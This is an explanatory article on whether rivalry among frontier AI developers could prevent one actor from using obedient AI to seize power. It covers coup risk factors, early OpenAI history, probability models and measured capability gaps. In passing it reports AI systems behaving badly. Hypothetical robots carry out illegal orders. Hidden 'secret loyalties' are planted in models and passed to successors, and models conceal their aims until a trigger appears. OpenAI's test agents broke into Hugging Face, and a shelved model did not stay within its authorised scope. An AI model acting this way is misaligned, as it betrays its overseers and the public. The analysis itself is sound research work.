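# Competition among frontier AI developers as a check on concentrated power

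## The claim that rival AI developers check one another

Frontier developers are organisations that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability then available. Around ten companies arguably qualify in late 2026, nearly all of them in the United States or China. Some people who worry that advanced AI could place too much power in too few hands find that number reassuring. They fear a single controller, meaning one person, company, government or small group that the decisive AI systems obey and nobody can stop. They argue that while several developers of similar strength compete, each checks the others, meaning it is able and willing to stop, reverse or deter another's bid for power.

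### The developers and what they spend

Three American-owned companies lead frontier AI development. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, makes Gemini. All three released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that later that month OpenAI and Anthropic were tied on the capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress.

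Two more American companies, Meta and xAI, train their own large models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse family. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and his rocket company SpaceX has since bought it, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted; it now operates as SpaceXAI. In China the main developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Baidu. Several of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though Alibaba kept its November flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer. Whether all of these companies count as frontier developers depends on how close their models must be to the most capable ones.

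AI companies are releasing models quickly. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models from four companies in 2026 up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. The total includes light, cheap variants as well as flagships, so it is a better measure of commercial activity than of the number of separate efforts to advance the frontier.

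Training a frontier AI model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Developers first adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing and code. They then train it further on tasks whose results can be scored, such as writing working programs or correct proofs. Both stages need very large numbers of specialised chips running together in data centres, and people who know how to keep the process from failing.

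Developing frontier AI has become more expensive than people in the field expected. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, asked for an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, at a capital cost of $12 million. He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually suffice for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Parekh puts OpenAI's compute commitments in November 2026 at about $750 billion and Anthropic's at about $895 billion. These commitments cover serving customers as well as training, so they are not the price of one model, but they indicate the scale on which a newcomer would have to plan.

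Money alone does not secure a place among frontier developers either. After delays to its own AI plans, Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base its future models on Google's Gemini (Shivam, 2026, *AI in 2026*).

### Why obedient AI could remove an old restraint

Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to produce what the state taxes. Any of these people can refuse, and if enough of them do, a coup or dictatorship will fail. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as one of the main historical limits on power.

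Obedient AI here means AI that reliably does what its controller orders, whatever the effect on others. If such AI could do the work of soldiers and staff, a ruler would no longer have to win those people over. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. Someone with an AI workforce could attempt a project of that size without persuading human workers that it was acceptable.

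80,000 Hours argues that governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, contented workers pay more tax and rebel less. It says this reason would weaken if AI companies came to supply most of the state's revenue, even in a country that still held elections.

A partly automated army might be enough for a coup. Forethought points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. After the coup, strikes and civil disobedience would be much less effective, and the new ruler could replace even the supporters who helped.

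All of this assumes AI much better than what exists today. Forethought has in mind systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and robots that can do a soldier's physical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Performance on office work is weak evidence about military robotics, but the result is a reason to treat the replacement of whole institutions as a forecast.

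Forethought names three risk factors that such systems would bring.

The most visible risk is AI that is loyal to institutional leaders. Forethought does not expect slavish loyalty by default, because there will be pressure for government and military systems to follow the law, but it is concerned that this pressure could give way. In one of its scenarios, tension with a rival power leads a military to buy AI-controlled robots in a hurry. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, and in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders.

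The second risk factor is secret loyalties, where an AI system could appear to serve its institution while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading developer, who could instruct the company's internal AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors, including systems used by the armed forces. Researchers have already built models that conceal their aims until a trigger appears, but Forethought judged in 2025 that building a secret loyalty into a prominent system without detection would still be very difficult.

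The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A few executives or officials might have AI that is far better than their opponents' at designing weapons, breaking into computer systems or planning political strategy. They could use it to build their own military force or hack the existing one, even if the state had not yet deployed AI in its army.

Rivalry between developers most directly affects exclusive access. Forethought writes that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors "could keep each other in check". Rivals might also help detect secret loyalties, since an auditor whose AI is much weaker than the developer's may miss them. Forethought recommends buying military systems from several providers. It thinks a single frontier project would significantly raise the risk of a takeover,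 but that a serious risk would remain even with several similarly capable companies.

### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google DeepMind

The idea that a rival could act as a safeguard shaped the AI industry from early on. DeepMind was founded in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Tom's Hardware considers DeepMind's success probably one of the major reasons OpenAI exists. The evidence for that motive is unusually good because Musk later sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the case made the founders' correspondence public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this correspondence.

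On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he wrote that the AI's purpose would be individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". In the same email he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use it when the right use was unclear.

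These messages express both the idea that a better organisation should win the race and the idea that nobody should win it outright. The two do not fit together very well, and Musk moved between them. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. In April he explained, through an aide, that the founders had created OpenAI so that no one company or person would control the power of AI.

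Brockman came closest to the modern argument in March 2016, when a *Wired* fact-checker asked whether OpenAI believed in putting the most sophisticated AI into as many hands as possible. He drafted a reply saying that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could hold back any one bad actor. He added that he would not claim to have all the answers, and Musk approved the wording.

That reply depends heavily on the condition that capabilities are equal, and the founders had already agreed on a policy that could undermine it. In January 2016 a correspondent had warned Musk that publishing everything might make AI more dangerous. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Everyone should benefit from the results, he said, but the company need not share the science. Musk agreed. Under that plan, only organisations that could build AI themselves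 would have the power to check a bad actor.

Founding OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind left open the question of who would restrain OpenAI. By the summer of 2017 its founders had concluded that a non-profit could not raise enough money for compute, and they began to negotiate a for-profit structure. Musk wanted initial control, although he wrote that this would "change quickly" and that he expected about a quarter of the influence on a sixteen-member board. Sutskever and Brockman doubted that it would work out that way. On 20 September they reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and said that they feared one too. They told him it would therefore be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose.

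Talks collapsed the same day. In January 2018 Musk told colleagues that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure relative to Google, and he left the next month. According to OpenAI, he said Google DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. He started xAI five years later.

Both sides had reasons to present this history favourably. OpenAI chose which emails to publish on its own website, and Musk was a plaintiff when he testified in April 2026 that Google had once had all the money, computers and talent in AI and that "There was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the jury rejected his claims in May because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits. The judge accepted the verdict, though Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal,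 according to DW. The messages of 2015 and 2016 are better evidence for the history of the idea than the testimony, since the founders wrote them before they fell out.

### The argument in five premises

The claim now rests on commercial competition and self-interest rather than on one virtuous challenger. 80,000 Hours on balance considers extreme concentration of power a pressing danger, but it grants that power might stay distributed. Strong commercial competition could keep bringing better models to ordinary customers, and cheaper ways of improving models could lead to many more frontier companies. It also notes that most powerful people have an interest in preventing a takeover, because they might lose out to whoever took over.

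For rivalry to rule out a single controller, five things have to be true.

1. **No developer gains a lead that rivals cannot answer.** A lead is the time, in months, that a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. The main worry is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems. Forethought thinks the first project to achieve it might quickly move far beyond its competitors.

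2. **Several developers survive.** Training costs keep rising, and Forethought sees in frontier AI many features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several: huge costs up front and low costs for each extra customer.

3. **They decide separately.** Five companies that answer to the same investors, or that have learned to move together, may amount to fewer than five independent decisions.

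4. **No supplier or government can disable or command them all.** Developers need chips, data centres and legal permission to operate. Somebody who could withhold these from every developer, or give orders to every developer, would not have to outcompete any of them. Forethought also considers it possible that a government will merge the projects on its territory into one.

5. **They would use their position against a bid for power.** A company may be perfectly able to resist and still prefer to stay out of the fight, sell its services to the stronger side or make a bid of its own.

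If all five premises hold, anyone who tries to seize power with AI will face at least one opponent with comparable AI and the freedom and will to act. The first four premises establish that such an opponent exists and can act, and only the fifth addresses whether it will. The premises also affect one another. If high costs reduce the number of companies, for instance, those that remain may find it easier to coordinate.

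Evidence for one premise may have no bearing on another. Equal scores for two models on an index, for example, are evidence about the size of the lead but not about who owns the companies behind the models. Each premise is therefore tested separately, the first against measured gaps between models, the second against the economics of the market, the third against shareholdings and competition law, the fourth against supply chains and government powers, and the fifth against how developers have behaved when a government put pressure on one of them.

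## What one developer can do to stop another

To check another developer's bid for power, a developer must be both able and willing to act against it. To be able, it needs a good model, but it must also learn of the bid in time and have some way to interfere with it. To be willing, it must be prepared to accept the business it would actually lose or the retaliation it would face. Deterrence works only if the person planning the bid expects beforehand that the other developer can and will act.

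Market competition puts pressure on developers over the things customers pay for and can see. If OpenAI raises its prices or lets its models get worse, customers can move to Anthropic or Google, and the lost revenue gives OpenAI a reason to improve. But a company whose leaders privately used their best model to plan a seizure of power might still sell excellent products without overcharging anyone, since the revenue would help pay for the attempt.

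*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, similarly argues that people need to be able to change providers or obtain a review of a decision in practice, and that the theoretical presence of another product on the market is not enough. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) also gives competition a political purpose. It recalls that Americans in the New Deal era saw antitrust law as a way to discipline concentrated private power, and it proposes competing AI developers as a modern counterpart. But keeping companies separate only preserves actors who could resist, without giving them any particular means of doing so.

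### What a rival can do

When customers find that a developer is abusing its position, a rival can offer them a comparable service so that they can leave. The rival needs a model of similar ability, spare computing capacity and, for government work, permission to run on secure networks. It usually has a motive to help because it gets paid. The US Defense Department already has some alternatives. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that the department added xAI's and OpenAI's models to its AI portal in August 2026.

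Switching developers can be slow, though. The Defense Department fell out with Anthropic in February 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it was still moving classified work to other models in September. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was unclear whether the replacements were adequate. A boycott also hurts a developer only while it needs customers. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, describes a leading company that keeps its best systems to itself and uses them to develop weapons.

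Developers have a commercial motive to detect and expose a competitor's misuse of AI, but detecting it is difficult. Forethought argues that several projects of similar strength could use their AI systems to monitor one another's in high-stakes settings, which would not be possible if one project were far ahead. Even an equally capable developer would need access to its competitor's systems, however, and developers use new models internally before the public sees them.

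An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how exposure currently works. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had been running as part of a test. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the models involved was unreleased, so no rival could have bought and examined it. OpenAI came forward about an accident, but people making a deliberate bid for power would have had every reason not to.

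Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, since it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Rivalry between developers makes this harder to arrange. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters' sources said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact only confidential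 information.

Existing arrangements also leave the companies much control. METR (2026), another evaluator, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. If neutral evaluators have this much trouble getting access, a direct competitor is unlikely to get more.

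**A developer can supply defensive AI to those under attack.** The same break-in tested this too, with mixed results. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff needed AI to analyse the attackers' commands quickly. They first tried frontier models over the internet, which Fortune identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

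Having several developers helped, because when one company's models turned Hugging Face away, it could use another's. The replacement was open-weight, so Hugging Face did not need anyone's permission to use it during the emergency. The replacement also had to be good enough, and a model from outside the leading three developers was, though it might not have been against a much stronger attacker.

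**A developer can hire away a rival's dissenting staff**, such as an engineer who refuses to take part in something the rival is doing. This takes money and vacancies, and developers already have a motive because they compete for talent. The threat of losing these people can restrain the rival's leaders for as long as they depend on them, and those who leave may tell outsiders what is going on.

Confidentiality rules limit how much a recruit can reveal, and staff may be afraid to speak before they leave. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them believed they were dismissed for their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and disputed that it discouraged such contact. Hiring a rival's dissenters can also backfire, because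 it removes the people most likely to object from within. If AI systems take over the research, as Forethought expects they could, few humans may be left whose departure would matter.

A developer can lobby against a competitor or sue it. Large developers can afford lawyers and lobbyists, and they gain commercially when a regulator or court restrains a competitor. Musk had a rival company and ample money, yet his case against OpenAI failed because he sued too late. Courts can force a company to hand over documents, which a competitor can't do alone, but cases usually take months or years. The company that needs restraining can lobby too, and Forethought warns that a leader could seek restrictions on its competitors. Successful lobbying may also shift the danger from companies to government, since 80,000 Hours points out that stricter government oversight of AI companies could make a takeover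 by executives harder and one by officials easier.

### A fast bid, and the option of joining the winner

Most of these methods take time. Planned Obsolescence observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, but expects that gap to matter much more once AI greatly speeds up AI research. A company a few months ahead could then soon have systems that no rival's AI can adequately counter. The public might have to rely "on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude", as the blog puts it.

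A leader in that position could also attack first. Forethought suggests that the leader might hack its rivals to sabotage the training of their models, or even to make those models secretly loyal to the leader. Forethought considers such attacks risky for the attacker, but more likely if the government supports them or nobody can trace them.

Even a rival with enough time and ability may decide not to resist. Opposing a likely winner takes substantial resources, and if the opposition succeeds, everyone benefits, including companies that did nothing. Meanwhile, the likely winner can offer a merger, a contract or a share of the power. 80,000 Hours describes a similar case in an invented scenario, where the leading company, Apex, plans to merge with its competitor Paradox. The combined firm would have 60% of the compute used to train and run American AI systems. The president proposes to block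 the merger, then quietly drops the idea, and the executives of both companies go on to entrench their influence together.

However, a ruler with obedient AI could discard former allies, so executives who foresee this have a selfish reason to resist early. It is hard to say how much weight to give that reason, because they would have to recognise the danger while they can still act and prefer the risks of a fight to a generous offer.

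### One resister or every refusal

Whether more developers make people safer depends on who is trying to take power.

Suppose first that the leaders of one developer make the attempt. Let n be the number of rivals, and let q be the chance that each rival is both able and willing to stop it. A given rival fails with probability 1 − q, and all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^n. Only one needs to succeed, so the chance that the attempt is stopped is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

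Suppose a ruler wants AI that will obey illegal orders, and any of n developers could supply it. The ruler needs only one developer to agree, so all n must refuse to stop him. If each developer refuses independently with probability r, the chance that they all refuse is r^n.

With q and r both set at 0.7, the results are:

| Number of companies, n | At least one rival stops a developer's bid | Every developer refuses a ruler |
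|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.17 |

The figure of 0.7 is illustrative, since nobody has measured either probability. Both formulas also assume for now that the companies' decisions are independent, so one company's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

The direction of the result does not depend on the choice of 0.7. If five rivals each had only a 0.3 chance of stopping a developer's bid, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 0.83. A united refusal fails if even one company gives in, so each of five developers would have to refuse with a probability of about 0.93 to keep the chance of a united refusal at 0.7.

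When developers have similar models, rivals are better able to resist one developer's bid for power, but they are also better replacements for a developer that has refused a ruler. If only one company's model were good enough for the ruler's purpose, only that company's refusal would matter. Refusal by one of several suppliers still has some value, because replacing a model takes months, which may give courts, legislators or soldiers time to act.

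### Ambition against ambition

People who trust rivalry to restrain power often have the American constitution in mind. Its classic defence is *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay arguing for ratification and usually attributed to James Madison. Because Madison did not expect officials to be virtuous, he wanted to give those in each branch of government the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist encroachment by the others, so that their ambitions would check one another.

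AI developers have ambition. They also have what Madison called a will of their own, at least to the extent that they do not appoint or pay one another's leaders. But they lack the constitutional means to check one another. A president can veto a bill, and a legislature can refuse to fund the executive. Google has no comparable right to halt a training run at OpenAI, inspect its internal models or remove its chief executive.

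When two branches of government must agree on a measure, either can block it by declining to act, but a company cannot stop a competitor that way. It has to notice the danger, find a way to intervene and accept the losses involved, while the competitor carries on.

AI executives also have weaker personal motives to resist a rival than government officials do. Madison wanted to connect "the interest of the man" with the rights of his office, so that an official who gave way would lose some of his own power. An AI executive might profit from giving way, for instance by selling the company to the winner.

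Madison also argued that an unjust majority would seldom form in a large republic with many interests and religious sects, because too many different people would have to combine. That reasoning applies where an oppressor needs many people to join in. But a ruler who needs only one AI supplier is more likely to find a willing one when there are more suppliers.

### Building vetoes into the system

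A reasonable reply is that people could create vetoes for AI, as they have created others. Contracts are the obvious place to start. Forethought recommends that agreements between developers and governments give both sides real bargaining power, including the power to veto especially dangerous projects or deployments. It considers such contracts relatively practical to put in place, and notes that they would be hard to undo because a government cannot unilaterally change the terms of service for the AI it buys. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that one of the agreements signed in May calls for human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Such a clause gives the supplier grounds for complaint, but it amounts to a veto only if the supplier can detect a breach and withdraw the model.

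Governments have adopted buying from several providers more readily than any other remedy. In July 2025 the Defense Department chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The May 2026 agreements covered seven companies. *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026), a Federal News Network opinion piece, presents the policy as a safeguard against dependence on systems that the government cannot inspect or replace, but accepts that combining many suppliers' products will be harder.

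Forethought supports the same policy mainly to guard against secret loyalties. If military systems come from independent AI projects, one corrupt executive cannot plant a hidden allegiance in all of them. Forethought acknowledges that several contractors might still build their products with AI from the same project, which would create a single point of failure despite the apparent variety.

Having several AI providers can also restrain a buyer, depending on how the buyer uses them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in May that when one partner did not want to work on the department's terms, officials "made sure that we had multiple different providers", according to Newsmax. When a buyer uses providers as substitutes in this way, each additional one makes it easier for the buyer to get around a refusal.

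The alternative is to require agreement among developers' systems. Suppose that an armed robot could carry out certain orders only if systems from three independent developers all judged them lawful. A ruler would then need three systems to accept an order instead of one. If each system had a 0.7 chance of refusing an illegal order, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would refuse would be 0.97, the same as for three rivals facing a developer's bid.

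Under such a rule, any one of the systems could block a lawful order by mistake or because its developer had told it to. Madison saw the same difficulty in an absolute veto, which he thought officials might be too timid to use on ordinary occasions and might "perfidiously" abuse on extraordinary ones. The rule would also have to be imposed by someone other than the person it restrains, since a ruler who designs his own purchasing system has no reason to include it.

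Requiring developers to share access is meant to stop any of them from keeping its best models to itself. Planned Obsolescence would require companies to sell anyone any model they use internally. Forethought also wants strategic advice from AI to be widely available, but it would restrict dangerous capabilities to trusted groups. Hacking tools, for example, would go first to the people securing critical systems, and several government bodies would oversee military uses. Forethought's version is safer against terrorists, but it gives someone the power to decide who counts as trusted. Both versions need an outside body to verify that a company has not held back a better model, and evaluators have trouble getting the access they would need to check.

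Access is also a poor safeguard if the leader can cut it off in a crisis. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) addresses this problem between states by proposing processors with built-in mechanisms for enforcing agreed rules. A leading state could run its model on processors controlled by another state, giving that state private access that the leader could not revoke, while keeping safeguards in place. The processors could also require several states' approval before a large training run. That would be a veto in Madison's sense, but it would work only if the states agreed to it and installed the hardware before one of them was so far ahead that it no longer needed the others' consent.

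## How far ahead the leading developer is, and when a lead becomes decisive

### The gaps between released models

No AI model has stayed clearly ahead of its competitors for long since early 2024. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale for comparing models over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led on this scale for about a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for just over three months, the longest of any model after GPT-4. These figures are for individual models, so a company whose new model overtook its own previous leader could have led for longer.

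In late October 2026, the five highest-scoring models came from three companies and were within three points of one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169 points, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. GPT-5 scored 150 on its release in August 2025, so the top score has risen by roughly one and a half points a month. At that rate, a three-point lead represents about two months of progress.

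The index can barely detect a gap that small. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) had earlier put Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164, two or three points below Epoch's October scores for the same models. Epoch has also replaced its estimation method. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

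Which developer leads also depends on the subject. Lee found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Software engineering may matter more for a lasting lead, since so much of AI research is writing and running code. The order has since changed again. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

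Developers outside the top three are further behind. Many of them are Chinese companies that publish open-weight models, and several groups have measured how far these models trail the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from resampled test results and treated the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, or eight points on the index. The lag is six months under a stricter rule that the open model's central score must be higher. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

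*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how far open-weight models lag the frontier in hacking ability. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on the short tasks, but in the simulation it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

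More recent estimates do not clearly show that narrowing continuing. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests, though they warned that some scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model from December 2025 and similar on cyber tasks to one from February 2026. By that assessment, the lag is longer for general ability than for hacking, the reverse of Epoch's finding. Most of the evaluators' estimates for 2026 fall between four and seven months.

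### Why the real lead may be longer

All these comparisons concern models that outsiders could test. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so the gap between two companies' public models equals the real gap only if both companies hold their best models back for the same time. The real lead is the public lead plus the leader's delay, minus the rival's. If the public lead is two months, and the leader waits four months before release while its rival waits one, the real lead is five months. Outsiders usually know the public lead but have to guess the two delays.

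Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is the best-documented case of a restricted model. Anthropic gave it to selected partners, and AISI tested it. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, one version completed The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack, in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six. The later version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

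OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month and completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. By late July, four publicly available closed models could finish it, the strongest in six or seven attempts, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On this test, publicly available models caught up with the restricted model in about three months.

Developers have held back other models for different reasons and lengths of time. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. OpenAI has limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers; PYMNTS reported that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in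 which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Such a model may extend its owner's nominal lead but be of little use for seizing power, because the owner cannot rely on it to follow orders.

Public benchmarks may also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Epoch thinks open-weight developers probably tune their models more aggressively to well-known tests, since these models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applied to Epoch's average of four months, that would mean a lag of nearly eight. It also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them sometimes use outside hosting companies, which may serve the open models in a degraded form.

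An average can also hide a large gap in one dangerous skill. In July AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3, which does well on general benchmarks, against leading American models. They scored how far each model got towards exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 32.2%. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results reflect what the developers themselves could do with their models, which is what matters if a developer's own leaders are the danger.

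### From months to capability

How much a lead is worth depends on what the leader's systems can already do and how quickly they are improving. GPT-4 led for a year, but OpenAI gained no power over any military because the model was not capable enough for a year's lead to provide it.

Suppose some measure of capability is multiplied by G each year. A leader who is m months ahead of a follower then has G^(m/12) times the follower's capability, because that is how much capability grows in m months.

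Researchers have estimated growth in one such measure, the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. If the horizon doubles every T months, it grows each year by a factor of G = 2^(12/T). Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AISI estimated T at 4.7 months for cyber tasks and METR estimated it at 4.2 months for software engineering, which makes G about 6 and 7 respectively.

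The table gives the leader's advantage at several lags and rates of growth.

| Follower's lag | G = 6 (roughly the present) | G = 10 | G = 100 | G = 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 months | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 7 months | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15 | 56 |

At present rates, the best closed models can handle tasks about two or three times as long as the best open-weight models can. The firm Lyptus Research found a similar gap in a separate study. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus used 291 tasks and found a doubling time of 5.7 months and an open-model lag of the same length, so open models were one doubling behind.

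The columns on the right do not require an enormous acceleration. If research runs k times as fast, each calendar year contains k years of progress at the old rate, and G becomes G^k. If G starts at 10, doubling the speed of research raises it to 100, and tripling the speed raises it to 1,000. This arithmetic is behind Planned Obsolescence's warning that a gap of a few months could come to matter much more.

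The table is a rough guide. A system that can do tasks twice as long is not twice as powerful in general. The extra ability might make no practical difference, or it might let the system take full control of a machine where it could previously manage only a partial exploit. The growth rate is also uncertain. AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend, partly because both models succeeded on nearly all of its longest tasks.

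More compute can make up for part of a lead. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. On Lyptus's trend, that improvement equals about ten months of progress. A follower with spare chips might therefore match a leader that is short of them, at least on tasks where using more tokens helps. A leader with far more chips than its rivals would be further ahead than the models' release dates suggest.

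### Whether automated research would pull the leader away

Suppose a developer with a four-month lead is the first to automate its research, and its progress triples in speed. By the time the follower reaches the same stage four months later, the leader has made progress that would previously have taken a year. If the follower then speeds up just as much, it remains four months behind, but the gap in capability is three times as large as before because each month now brings three times as much progress.

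The calendar lead also grows if the follower cannot repeat what the leader did. The leader might use its better products to win the revenue and chips that others need, or stop releasing the models that followers learn from.

Forethought estimates how large an AI workforce one company could run. It starts from a projection that the largest AI company in 2030 will have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips, which could do about 10^23 operations a second. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies, day and night. Forethought considers the higher end more plausible. It also thinks each copy could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day.

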